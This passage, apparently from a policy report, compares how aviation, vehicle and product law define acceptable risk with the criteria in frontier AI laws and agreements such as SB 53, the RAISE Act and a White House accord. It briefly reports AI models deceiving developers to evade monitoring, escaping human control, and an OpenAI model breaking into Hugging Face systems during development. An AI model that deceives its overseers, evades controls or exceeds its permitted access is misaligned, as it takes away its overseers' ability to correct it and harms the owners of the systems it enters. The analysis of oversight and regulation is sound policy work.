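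The medical device test doesn't apply to cars, but it would probably lead to the opposite conclusion from US vehicle law. The cars prevent 20 of every 100 injury crashes, even after counting their extra collisions with emergency vehicles. If the crashes are about equally severe, the benefits outweigh the risks and the car is safe under this test. But a heart patient accepts a risk for the sake of their own health, while a firefighter at the roadside never agreed to the risk and gets only a small share of the benefit. This difference is a good reason to use the device test only for medicine.

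The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation would not cover the cars if they were taxis, because it excludes vehicles that a transport company operates for its passengers. Other laws would have to cover them.

### When a legal minimum becomes a selling point

If "safe" means passing a legal test, a company can meet the legal minimum and advertise its product as safe. Section 30102(a)(10) of Title 49 defines a vehicle safety standard as a "minimum standard". An advertisement could truthfully say that a car "meets every federal safety standard" when those standards cover its brakes and seat belts but not how its software reacts to a fire engine. Many buyers would conclude that the car drives safely. The meaning of "safe" shifts here as it does in the hospital example, except that here a law supplies the first meaning.

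The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, warned against a similar mistake after the United Nations vote. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the federation's advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

Defenders of legal tests can reply that meeting the minimum standard doesn't end a company's legal responsibility for safety. Under section 30103(e) of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that complies with a vehicle safety standard can still be liable in court. In the European Union, officials presume that a consumer product is safe if it meets the relevant published standards, but Article 7(3) lets them act anyway if evidence shows that the product is dangerous. The new United Nations rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring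 their cars on the road, according to UN News (2026).

The reply is more convincing about companies' legal duties than about what buyers believe. A lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, and few car buyers have read section 30103(e). The US federal minimum can also be the most a state may require. Where a federal standard covers an aspect of a car's performance, section 30103(b) lets states set only an identical standard, except for vehicles they buy for their own use.

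Advertising that promises a great deal may sometimes work against a company, because it may raise the level of safety that consumers can reasonably expect. Under Article 8 of the EU regulation, officials must consider those expectations when a product can't rely on published standards. A simpler remedy is to follow Guide 51's advice to be specific. If an advertisement said "Meets federal standards for brakes and seat belts", buyers would know what someone has checked, and they might ask about the software.

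## How aviation decides that a risk is small enough

Laws on cars, medical devices and consumer products mostly don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, but aviation rules do. A system failure that would destroy an airliner may happen, on average, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Safety engineers who complain that AI companies give no such figure have a precedent, though a narrow one. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, and nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets it. Aviation authorities also don't use it to rate software, sabotage or pilots' mistakes.

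### From a failure to an allowed probability

The main requirement in Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for large airplanes is that any catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines "extremely improbable" numerically in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also known as Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. The guidance describes one acceptable way to comply, and a manufacturer may propose another.

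Early in the design, the manufacturer defines a system and lists its functions. For each function, engineers work out what would happen to the airplane, and to the people in or near it, if the function stopped or went wrong. They classify each failure condition by severity, which determines how often the FAA will let it happen. They also have to consider combinations, because failures that are minor or major one at a time can be catastrophic together.

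| Class | Typical effect on people | Allowed probability, in words | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
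| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion |

From "minor" upward, each severity class has a limit 100 times stricter than the one before. "Extremely improbable" is also defined in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen in the whole working life of all airplanes of that type. In the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit.

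Engineers then analyze whether the design meets the limits. Suppose an airplane has two computers, either of which can keep its pitch control working, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But suppose one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both computers, such as overheating in a compartment they share. The airplane would then lose pitch control about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows.

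The FAA would object to this design even if the shared cause were much rarer. If nobody can show that failures are independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and with rare exceptions it assumes that any single failure will happen, however unlikely. Engineers therefore go through the airplane zone by zone, looking for leaks, fires, burst tires and maintenance errors that could disable a system and its backup together.

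Hidden failures cause a similar problem, since a backup may have stopped working weeks ago without anyone noticing. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that revised the rule, says the earlier regulations allowed the agency to certify an airplane in which one hidden failure and one more failure could cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit them. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

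Finally, the manufacturer writes up its conclusions, justifies its data and assumptions, adds any maintenance or pilot procedures that the analysis relies on, and asks the FAA to find that the design complies. The FAA won't accept a calculated probability below one in a billion as proof that a failure is extremely improbable if experience shows that the failure can happen. In the first version of the circular, from 1982, the FAA wrote that its findings rested on the technical judgment of its pilots and engineers, and that the analysis supplemented that judgment.

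The calculation also leaves out errors by pilots and mechanics, because the FAA does not think anyone can yet put a probability on them. If a warning is recognizable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Specialists have to check this assumption, sometimes in a simulator, but the final probability includes no chance that the pilots fail at that task. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress had the FAA emphasize that manufacturers must document pilots' response times clearly.

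### Where one in a billion comes from

British authorities derived the figure from their work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s. According to the FAA, they started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures in the airplane's systems caused 10 percent of these accidents, and reasoned that such failures should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

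It was impractical to analyze every hazard and add up the results, so the British assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

(1 in 1,000,000) × (1 in 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it since. Two of its three inputs were rough estimates, and the third was an assumption made for convenience. If an airplane had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which is the rate the British had started with for accidents from all causes.

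Like Starr's early work on nuclear power, the derivation begins with a risk that people were already living with, and it doesn't show that the public finds the risk acceptable. When the FAA introduced the numbers, it only wanted to make sure that adding more safety-critical systems to airplanes would not make catastrophic accidents more likely. The FAA says that it keeps the numbers because the safety of airplane systems in service has been acceptable, and that they are not goals for the accident rate.

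Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain what a limit of one failure per billion flight hours means for a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, which implies around 100 million flight hours in total, there is about a 10 percent chance that a failure at the limit will happen at least once. If each aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures. The limit is therefore less excessive than it sounds, because an airliner has many ways to fail and a successful model flies for a very long time.

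### Who drafts the criteria and who applies them

The FAA issues the rules, but outside experts draft much of their content. In the 1990s its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee had four working groups on related parts of the safety rules, and they reached inconsistent conclusions about hidden failures. In 2006 the FAA asked the committee to reconcile them. A new working group finished its recommendations in 2010. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted them in 2020, and the FAA published its own rule in August 2024.

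The FAA first published a draft for comment. Nearly all the organizations that responded wanted it to match the European rule more closely, because manufacturers that sell in both markets would otherwise have to satisfy two standards. The FAA largely agreed. The resulting rule is consistent with the European one, but it took 18 years to get from the request to a final rule.

Industry bodies write most of the detailed methods. SAE International publishes the standard techniques for safety assessment. For software, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* relies on guidance from RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. The FAA recognizes the same guidance.

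The people who apply the criteria may also come from industry. US law lets the FAA's administrator delegate examinations, tests and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people, including a manufacturer's employees. These "designees" act for the FAA under its supervision, and the FAA addresses its circular to them as well as to its own engineers.

Delegation is attractive because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and a public agency would struggle to employ enough specialists to check every part of every airplane. But the person who finds a risk small enough may then work for the company that wants to sell the airplane. A numerical limit gives some protection against this conflict of interest, since a designee can't change it. It gives much less protection if the designee accepts a doubtful assumption about how pilots will react, because the probability doesn't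 include that assumption.

### Why software has levels and no failure rate

Software faults are design mistakes that are present in every copy from the first day. Software doesn't wear out or corrode as a pump does. The FAA points out that a complex system may be impossible to test exhaustively because it has too many possible states.

Aviation therefore regulates how developers produce software. DO-178C, the current RTCA guidance, assigns software a level based on the severity of the failure it could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect). If the software could contribute to several failures, its level depends on the worst one, which DASA, Australia's defense aviation regulator, calls the "worst credible failure condition". According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, level A has 71 objectives, 33 of which require independence from the developer,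 while level C has 62, of which only 8 do.

Rapita's table also lists a failure rate beside each level, with one in a billion for level A. That rate is the limit for the failure condition, and the level is the amount of care that the developer must take because of it. Level A therefore doesn't mean that the software fails once in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

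Experts disagree about whether software can have a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini think it can, because although a faulty program always fails in the same circumstances, nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so the failures are random from the user's point of view. Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, which is seldom true. In their example, a program that mishandles February 29 starts running on March 1, 2016, works perfectly for 35,040 hours, and fails on February 29, 2020.

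This is a good reason to distrust a measured failure rate if nobody asked which conditions the test missed. It is a weaker reason to give up on probability, because an engineer who doesn't know whether a program contains such a fault is still uncertain about the next flight and has to decide whether the airplane may take off.

### What clean tests can show

The number of trials limits how low a failure rate testing can establish. Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent as a 95 percent upper bound, because a clean record would be surprising if p were any larger. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n.

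After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If an AI developer's model refuses all of 10,000 forbidden requests in testing, and users send a million such requests a day, the model could still fail about 300 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones users send.

The same formula requires about 3 billion hours without a failure to support a limit of one in a billion per hour. Daniels and Tudor show that the IEC's general standard for safety-related electronics gives the same figure for its highest level, and 4.6 billion hours for 99 percent confidence. One airplane would have to fly nonstop for more than 340,000 years to reach 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, would need around 900 years. If engineers changed the software in the meantime, they would have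 to start again or show that the change didn't matter.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the possible ways around this problem. One is to fix bugs and then predict the final version's reliability from the rate of improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability a flight-control system needs, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly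 5,000 years of running.

Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and have the versions vote, so that the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting can still make a system more reliable, but nobody can establish how much without measuring the joint failures, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

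Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They asked what a person who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for some time without failing. Under their assumptions, the person should give it a 50 percent chance of running for at least that long again, so 1,000 hours without failure would justify a 50 percent chance of another 1,000. To be equally confident about a billion hours, the person would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failing, or to have started with a strong and well-founded belief that it was reliable.

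A developer's record could supply such a belief, but only a modest one. If a method has produced a good enough program in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in a row, the estimated chance that the next program will fall short is still one in ten. The estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones.

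People have drawn opposite lessons from these results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe one group that thinks assigning probabilities to design faults wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. Another group cites the 1993 arguments to defend DO-178's approach, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate one in a billion, it is right to certify software without the demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions. They think good development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, not that it fails at some very low rate. They would estimate the probability that it is fault-free and admit when confidence is limited.

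They also find it discouraging that requirements have become stricter faster than the ability to check them has improved. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands. For a later British reactor design, the figure was once in a billion. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses supporting such low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong even though no one was dishonest.

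Aviation's practice has one strong defense, its record. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check software or other systems against their safety requirements, the process works better than anyone could have proved in advance. But the industry built that record over decades, mostly with trained operators and designs that engineers understood in detail. The record doesn't transfer to a new kind of software merely because its developer also follows a careful process.

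### Components that learn

Machine learning removes much of what the software levels depend on. The FAA expects developers to identify a system's requirements, confirm that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. A neural network gets its behavior from training, so an engineer can't point to the lines of code that meet a given requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers of such systems have to rely on testing from the outside, which yields very low confidence. They add that trying harder with ordinary methods won't help enough, because a critical system may need to be orders of magnitude more reliable than an everyday one.

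The FAA's 2024 circular cites industry standards for software, electronic hardware and security, but none for machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one, and both the FAA and EASA have published roadmaps for approving the technology in aircraft.

A manufacturer can already reduce its reliance on a learned component by adding a guard, a simpler program that checks each output and blocks dangerous ones. Suppose a learned autopilot issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one dangerous command in a million. Together they would let one through about once in a billion hours. Engineers could support the guard's figure by running about 3 million tests on a computer without a miss, which is feasible. Supporting the combined figure through flight testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, which is not. The test commands would have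 to resemble the autopilot's real mistakes, and the guard must not fail in the same situations as the autopilot.

A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A short program can check whether a command would pitch an airplane up too steeply, but checking whether a paragraph of medical advice is correct may be nearly as hard as writing it. A guard therefore suits an autopilot better than a general-purpose chatbot, although it could do narrow checks on a chatbot, such as blocking any drug dose above a published maximum.

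### Severity classes and capability thresholds

Aviation sets an acceptable probability for each class of severity. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a severity class, but none of them states an acceptable probability of harm.

The companies could answer that aviation treats software the same way. A capability threshold resembles a software level because both call for stricter precautions when the possible outcome is worse, and nobody calculates a failure rate for either. This is a fair answer to a critic who thinks every part of an airplane has a measured probability of failure.

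But aviation's software levels only partly resemble AI companies' thresholds. The software levels are one part of a larger analysis, in which engineers have already listed the failure conditions, ruled out single failures that could cause a catastrophe and provided backups. Industry bodies wrote the objectives for each level and public authorities recognized them, so a manufacturer can't quietly relax them for its own product, whereas an AI company chooses both the threshold and the safeguards that go with it.

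The FAA defines "extremely improbable" in a way that a critic can apply, but Anthropic's risk report doesn't define "very unlikely" in this way. If a failure that was called extremely improbable occurs in service, there is strong reason to doubt the original claim. Anthropic could similarly define "very unlikely" to mean, for example, that it doesn't expect the harm in the lifetime of any model it releases. That would fall well short of a measured probability, but readers would know what the company was claiming.

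### Misuse and events without precedent

AI developers have two good reasons to resist aviation's numbers. The first is that attackers choose their requests, so misuse is not a random failure. The trials are not independent, and the 3/n formula doesn't apply. A model could refuse 10,000 requests from a test set and fail on the first one that a skilled attacker designs. The FAA doesn't try to calculate such risks either. It requires engineers to consider external events such as lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires in their analysis, but excludes sabotage.

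Engineers in other industries describe attackers specifically without giving a probability. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nuclear engineers define the worst events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and do the same for hostile acts using a "design basis threat". An AI developer could similarly claim that five people with graduate training in biology, working for three months, could not get past a model's safeguards, and testers could try to disprove it. The claim would leave open how many stronger attackers exist, which is a question more for intelligence agencies than for the developer.

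The other reason is that the worst potential harms from AI have no accident record. The British had an accident rate to divide up, but without one, a figure of one in a billion for AI systems escaping human control would be made up.

The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lights, from the probability limits because too many different things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A company that lacks a base rate can therefore reasonably object to a demand for a number, but that is a poor reason to object to someone outside the company deciding which precautions are necessary.

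A company can be specific about risk even when it lacks data. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A developer could write, for example, that it is 80 percent confident that the chance of a given harm is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The figures would be a judgment, and perhaps a bad one, but outsiders could dispute them and compare them with other developers' figures.

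### What would settle the dispute

Developers can already collect evidence that could largely settle the dispute over numbers for common harms. To show with 95 percent confidence that a medical model recommends a wrong drug dose in fewer than one reply in 200, a developer would need about 600 representative cases without an error. To show a rate below one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. The developer could publish its predicted error rate before release, and hospitals could compare it with the rate they observed. If the predictions held up over several models, safety engineers would have to accept that AI systems can have meaningful failure rates in a defined use. Otherwise, the engineers would have strong grounds for keeping the models out of any use that requires such a rate.

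Better records would also help show whether a careful process can stand in for a number. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that after 20 years there was little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. For instance, nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false. AI companies could keep such records for their safeguards by counting how often a model that passed every test later did what the tests were supposed to rule out.

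No feasible amount of testing can show that a catastrophe is a one-in-a-billion event, for an airplane's software or for an AI model. Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options when the evidence falls short: using the system with limited confidence that it is safe enough, openly setting a less strict requirement, or not using the system. They considered setting a less strict requirement a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

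## Who writes and checks the safety criteria for frontier AI

In aviation, public authorities have the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, even though industry drafts much of the detail. The first US state laws on frontier AI leave much more to the companies. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan, but it chooses how much risk the plan allows. It can break the law by ignoring its plan or lying about it, but a weak plan is legal if it covers the required topics.

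### California's SB 53

California's law, which the governor approved in September 2025, doesn't define "safe". Instead, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk", which is what developers have to manage. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

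- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk from information doesn't count if the public can get much the same information without an AI model, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

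The definition of a catastrophe in California's SB 53 leaves out many serious harms. Suppose a hospital's AI model recommends wrong doses that kill 60 patients over a year. SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophe, because the patients died in separate incidents and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. The definition also gives no probability, unlike Britain's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and the law sets no acceptable level.

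A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a model, and it causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

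A single injury is enough for the first and third kinds of incident, and the fourth requires none. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

OpenAI might not have had to report its model's break-in at Hugging Face under these definitions. The break-in fits none of the four kinds unless it injured someone, did catastrophic damage or involved the model deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI has since supported a rule for such cases. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that a company should have to notify an organization promptly if a model circumvents its security during development or evaluation and gets into protected systems.

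The law requires a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, only from "large" frontier developers. These are companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The plan must describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. No official has to approve the plan or the model. The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and sends the state confidential summaries about internal use, normally every three months.

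The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misstates its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. Lawmakers had reduced it from $10 million, according to a late bill analysis from the California Legislature. An earlier draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030. The California State Assembly explained that this date gave the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

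SB 53 does not itself punish a developer for causing harm. If a model helped a terrorist kill 60 people, the developer would owe no penalty under this law as long as it had followed its plan, told the truth and reported the attack on time. Other laws would still apply, including those that let victims sue.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the act has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53 and requires identical plans and transparency reports. Like SB 53, it will therefore not cover the case of the 60 hospital patients.

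The New York and California laws differ mainly in who can add to the rules. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that may adopt regulations to carry out the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to a few definitions. The New York office might specify what an adequate risk assessment contains, which would give developers a criterion they did not write. It might also limit itself to paperwork. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the office and the state's attorney general will divide enforcement between them. IRMI notes that private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

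Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act is legally binding. The Code concerns models with "systemic risk", a broader term than California's "catastrophic risk". A company that signs still writes its own safety framework and makes the first judgment of whether its model's risk is acceptable.

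### One company's plan for two laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single plan for both California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document uses "systemic risk" for both California's term and the EU's. One report on each model serves as both the "transparency report" that California requires and the "Safety and Security Model Report" for the EU.

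OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while its document for regulators includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would be severe under the second definition but not the first. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and explains that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires, but the law is stricter on this point.

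OpenAI also paraphrases California's law slightly inaccurately. It writes "50 fatalities", but SB 53 counts both deaths and serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 100 would meet California's definition but not reach OpenAI's figure. This is probably a drafting shortcut, since OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", and the statute applies regardless of what the company writes. But employees who relied on OpenAI's wording could overlook a risk that the law covers.

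The laws did affect what OpenAI tracks. In April 2025 it had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, but the new document lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, so the category presumably comes from European rules. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the plan now covers manipulation because of an outside rule and still has no test for it that a model could fail.

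OpenAI promises not to release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but doesn't say what those levels are. It says it "may" ask outside experts for advice. Its legal department oversees changes to the document that contains this promise, and board members review the important ones. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had, which is more cautious than anything SB 53 requires.

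### The White House accord

Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that under the order, the government asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The government kept its framework for these reviews confidential, so the public can't tell what the reviewers mean by "safe". In September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

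On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough power, accept outside audits, and have an independent board committee review the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

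The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
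| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Each company can apparently write its own version of the standards due in January. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired before the standards are written could help a company improve them, but would then be checking its own advice. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

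An auditor can only be as strict as the criteria allow. If a company's standard required staff to review one in every 1,000 of a model's actions, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the model misbehaved in the other 999. The company could then advertise the audit as proof that its model was safe.

The accord also has no rules about who may be an auditor. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor asks for such rules to protect firms that do the work properly from firms that undercut them. The writer has a commercial interest in the rules, but the concern is reasonable because a company that can choose any auditor can choose a lenient one.

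The table below compares the accord with the laws.

| Regime | What "safety" covers | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | What a developer can be punished for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from the California Legislature | Catastrophic risk | The developer | The developer; the attorney general can sue | Breaking its plan, misdescribing its risks or compliance, failing to publish or report |
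| RAISE Act, as Morrison Foerster and Davis Polk describe it | Catastrophic risk, defined as in SB 53 | The developer, perhaps with rules from a state office | The developer, the state office and the attorney general | Breaching duties much like California's |
| EU Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Systemic risk, including manipulation | The developer, within the terms of the Code | The developer first, then EU regulators | Breaching the AI Act |
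| White House accord, as Stan and Duball describe it | Models' capabilities and alignment, especially unauthorized access to computer systems | The developer | An auditor that the developer hires, and a board committee | Nothing |

### Proposals for outside testing

In the United States, a manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new airliner design meets the rules before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA can refuse to certify the design, and it can suspend or withdraw a certificate it has already issued. None of the regimes in the table gives a public body a comparable routine power over AI models, though several proposals would create part of that power.

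OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews each provision. The law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to disclose the findings and its response to them.

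Khan sees a legitimate reason to avoid a single government gatekeeper, but objects that the rule would let a model through when the testing center was overloaded, whereas an overloaded FAA delays an airplane. Khan suggests giving the center a limited extension instead. The blueprint also relies on companies' liability for severe harm, which Khan considers inadequate for the worst cases because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

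About a week later, Anthropic proposed a regime much closer to the FAA's. As Khan summarizes it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. These powers correspond to the FAA's powers to refuse or withdraw a certificate. Reversal would work only for models that stay on their developers' computers. The FAA can ground an airplane, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so the government would have to rely on testing such models before release.

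Anthropic's later draft gave the government less power. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license. This reverses the burden of proof in aviation, where the manufacturer has to show that its design complies. As in the benzene case, the burden of proof could decide the outcome, because evidence about a new model is usually poor.

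The laws that Amodei proposed in November were stronger in some respects. Besides risk assessments and outside testing, they would put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. That goes beyond aviation regulation, because a manufacturer doesn't need the FAA's permission to start designing an airplane. One reason to go further with AI is that, unlike an airplane that is still being designed, a dangerous model could do harm inside the company building it.

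Two California bills that would regulate the people who check AI systems had passed the legislature by September 9, 2026, when OpenAI endorsed them. According to Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified, independent organizations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence and transparency requirements. The bills would help with undemanding auditors. But as Lehane describes them, they resemble aviation's system of delegating tests to qualified private people, except that there is no authority behind the auditors that can refuse a certificate.

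OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal testing methods existed, the duties in SB 53 would disappear and nothing would replace them for years.

### Whether developers should write their own criteria

Developers know the most about their models. Even Khan, who criticizes OpenAI's blueprint, writes that most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies and that a credible government evaluator would have to hire people from them. There is also no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress toward AI that improves itself. An FAA-style regulator could therefore fail a model on two of the most serious risks without an agreed test for either.

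Detailed rules can go out of date before they take effect. The FAA took 18 years to revise its rule on hidden failures, and AI went from recognizing cats in photographs to writing software in less time. Khan gives the example of a 2022 federal law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report. The California Legislature anticipated this problem and told a state department to review some of SB 53's definitions every year.

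These are good reasons to let developers help design the tests, but not to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. In aviation, the FAA sets the required result but lets manufacturers propose how to demonstrate it. A similar rule for AI could set the acceptable chance of harm and let the methods of demonstrating it change as fast as the models do.

The main objection to self-written criteria is that a company can change them when they start to hurt its business. Anthropic has already dropped its general promise to pause, and under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Keeping a limit hurts a company's business most when its rivals don't share that limit, and that is when a company with such an exception will drop it.

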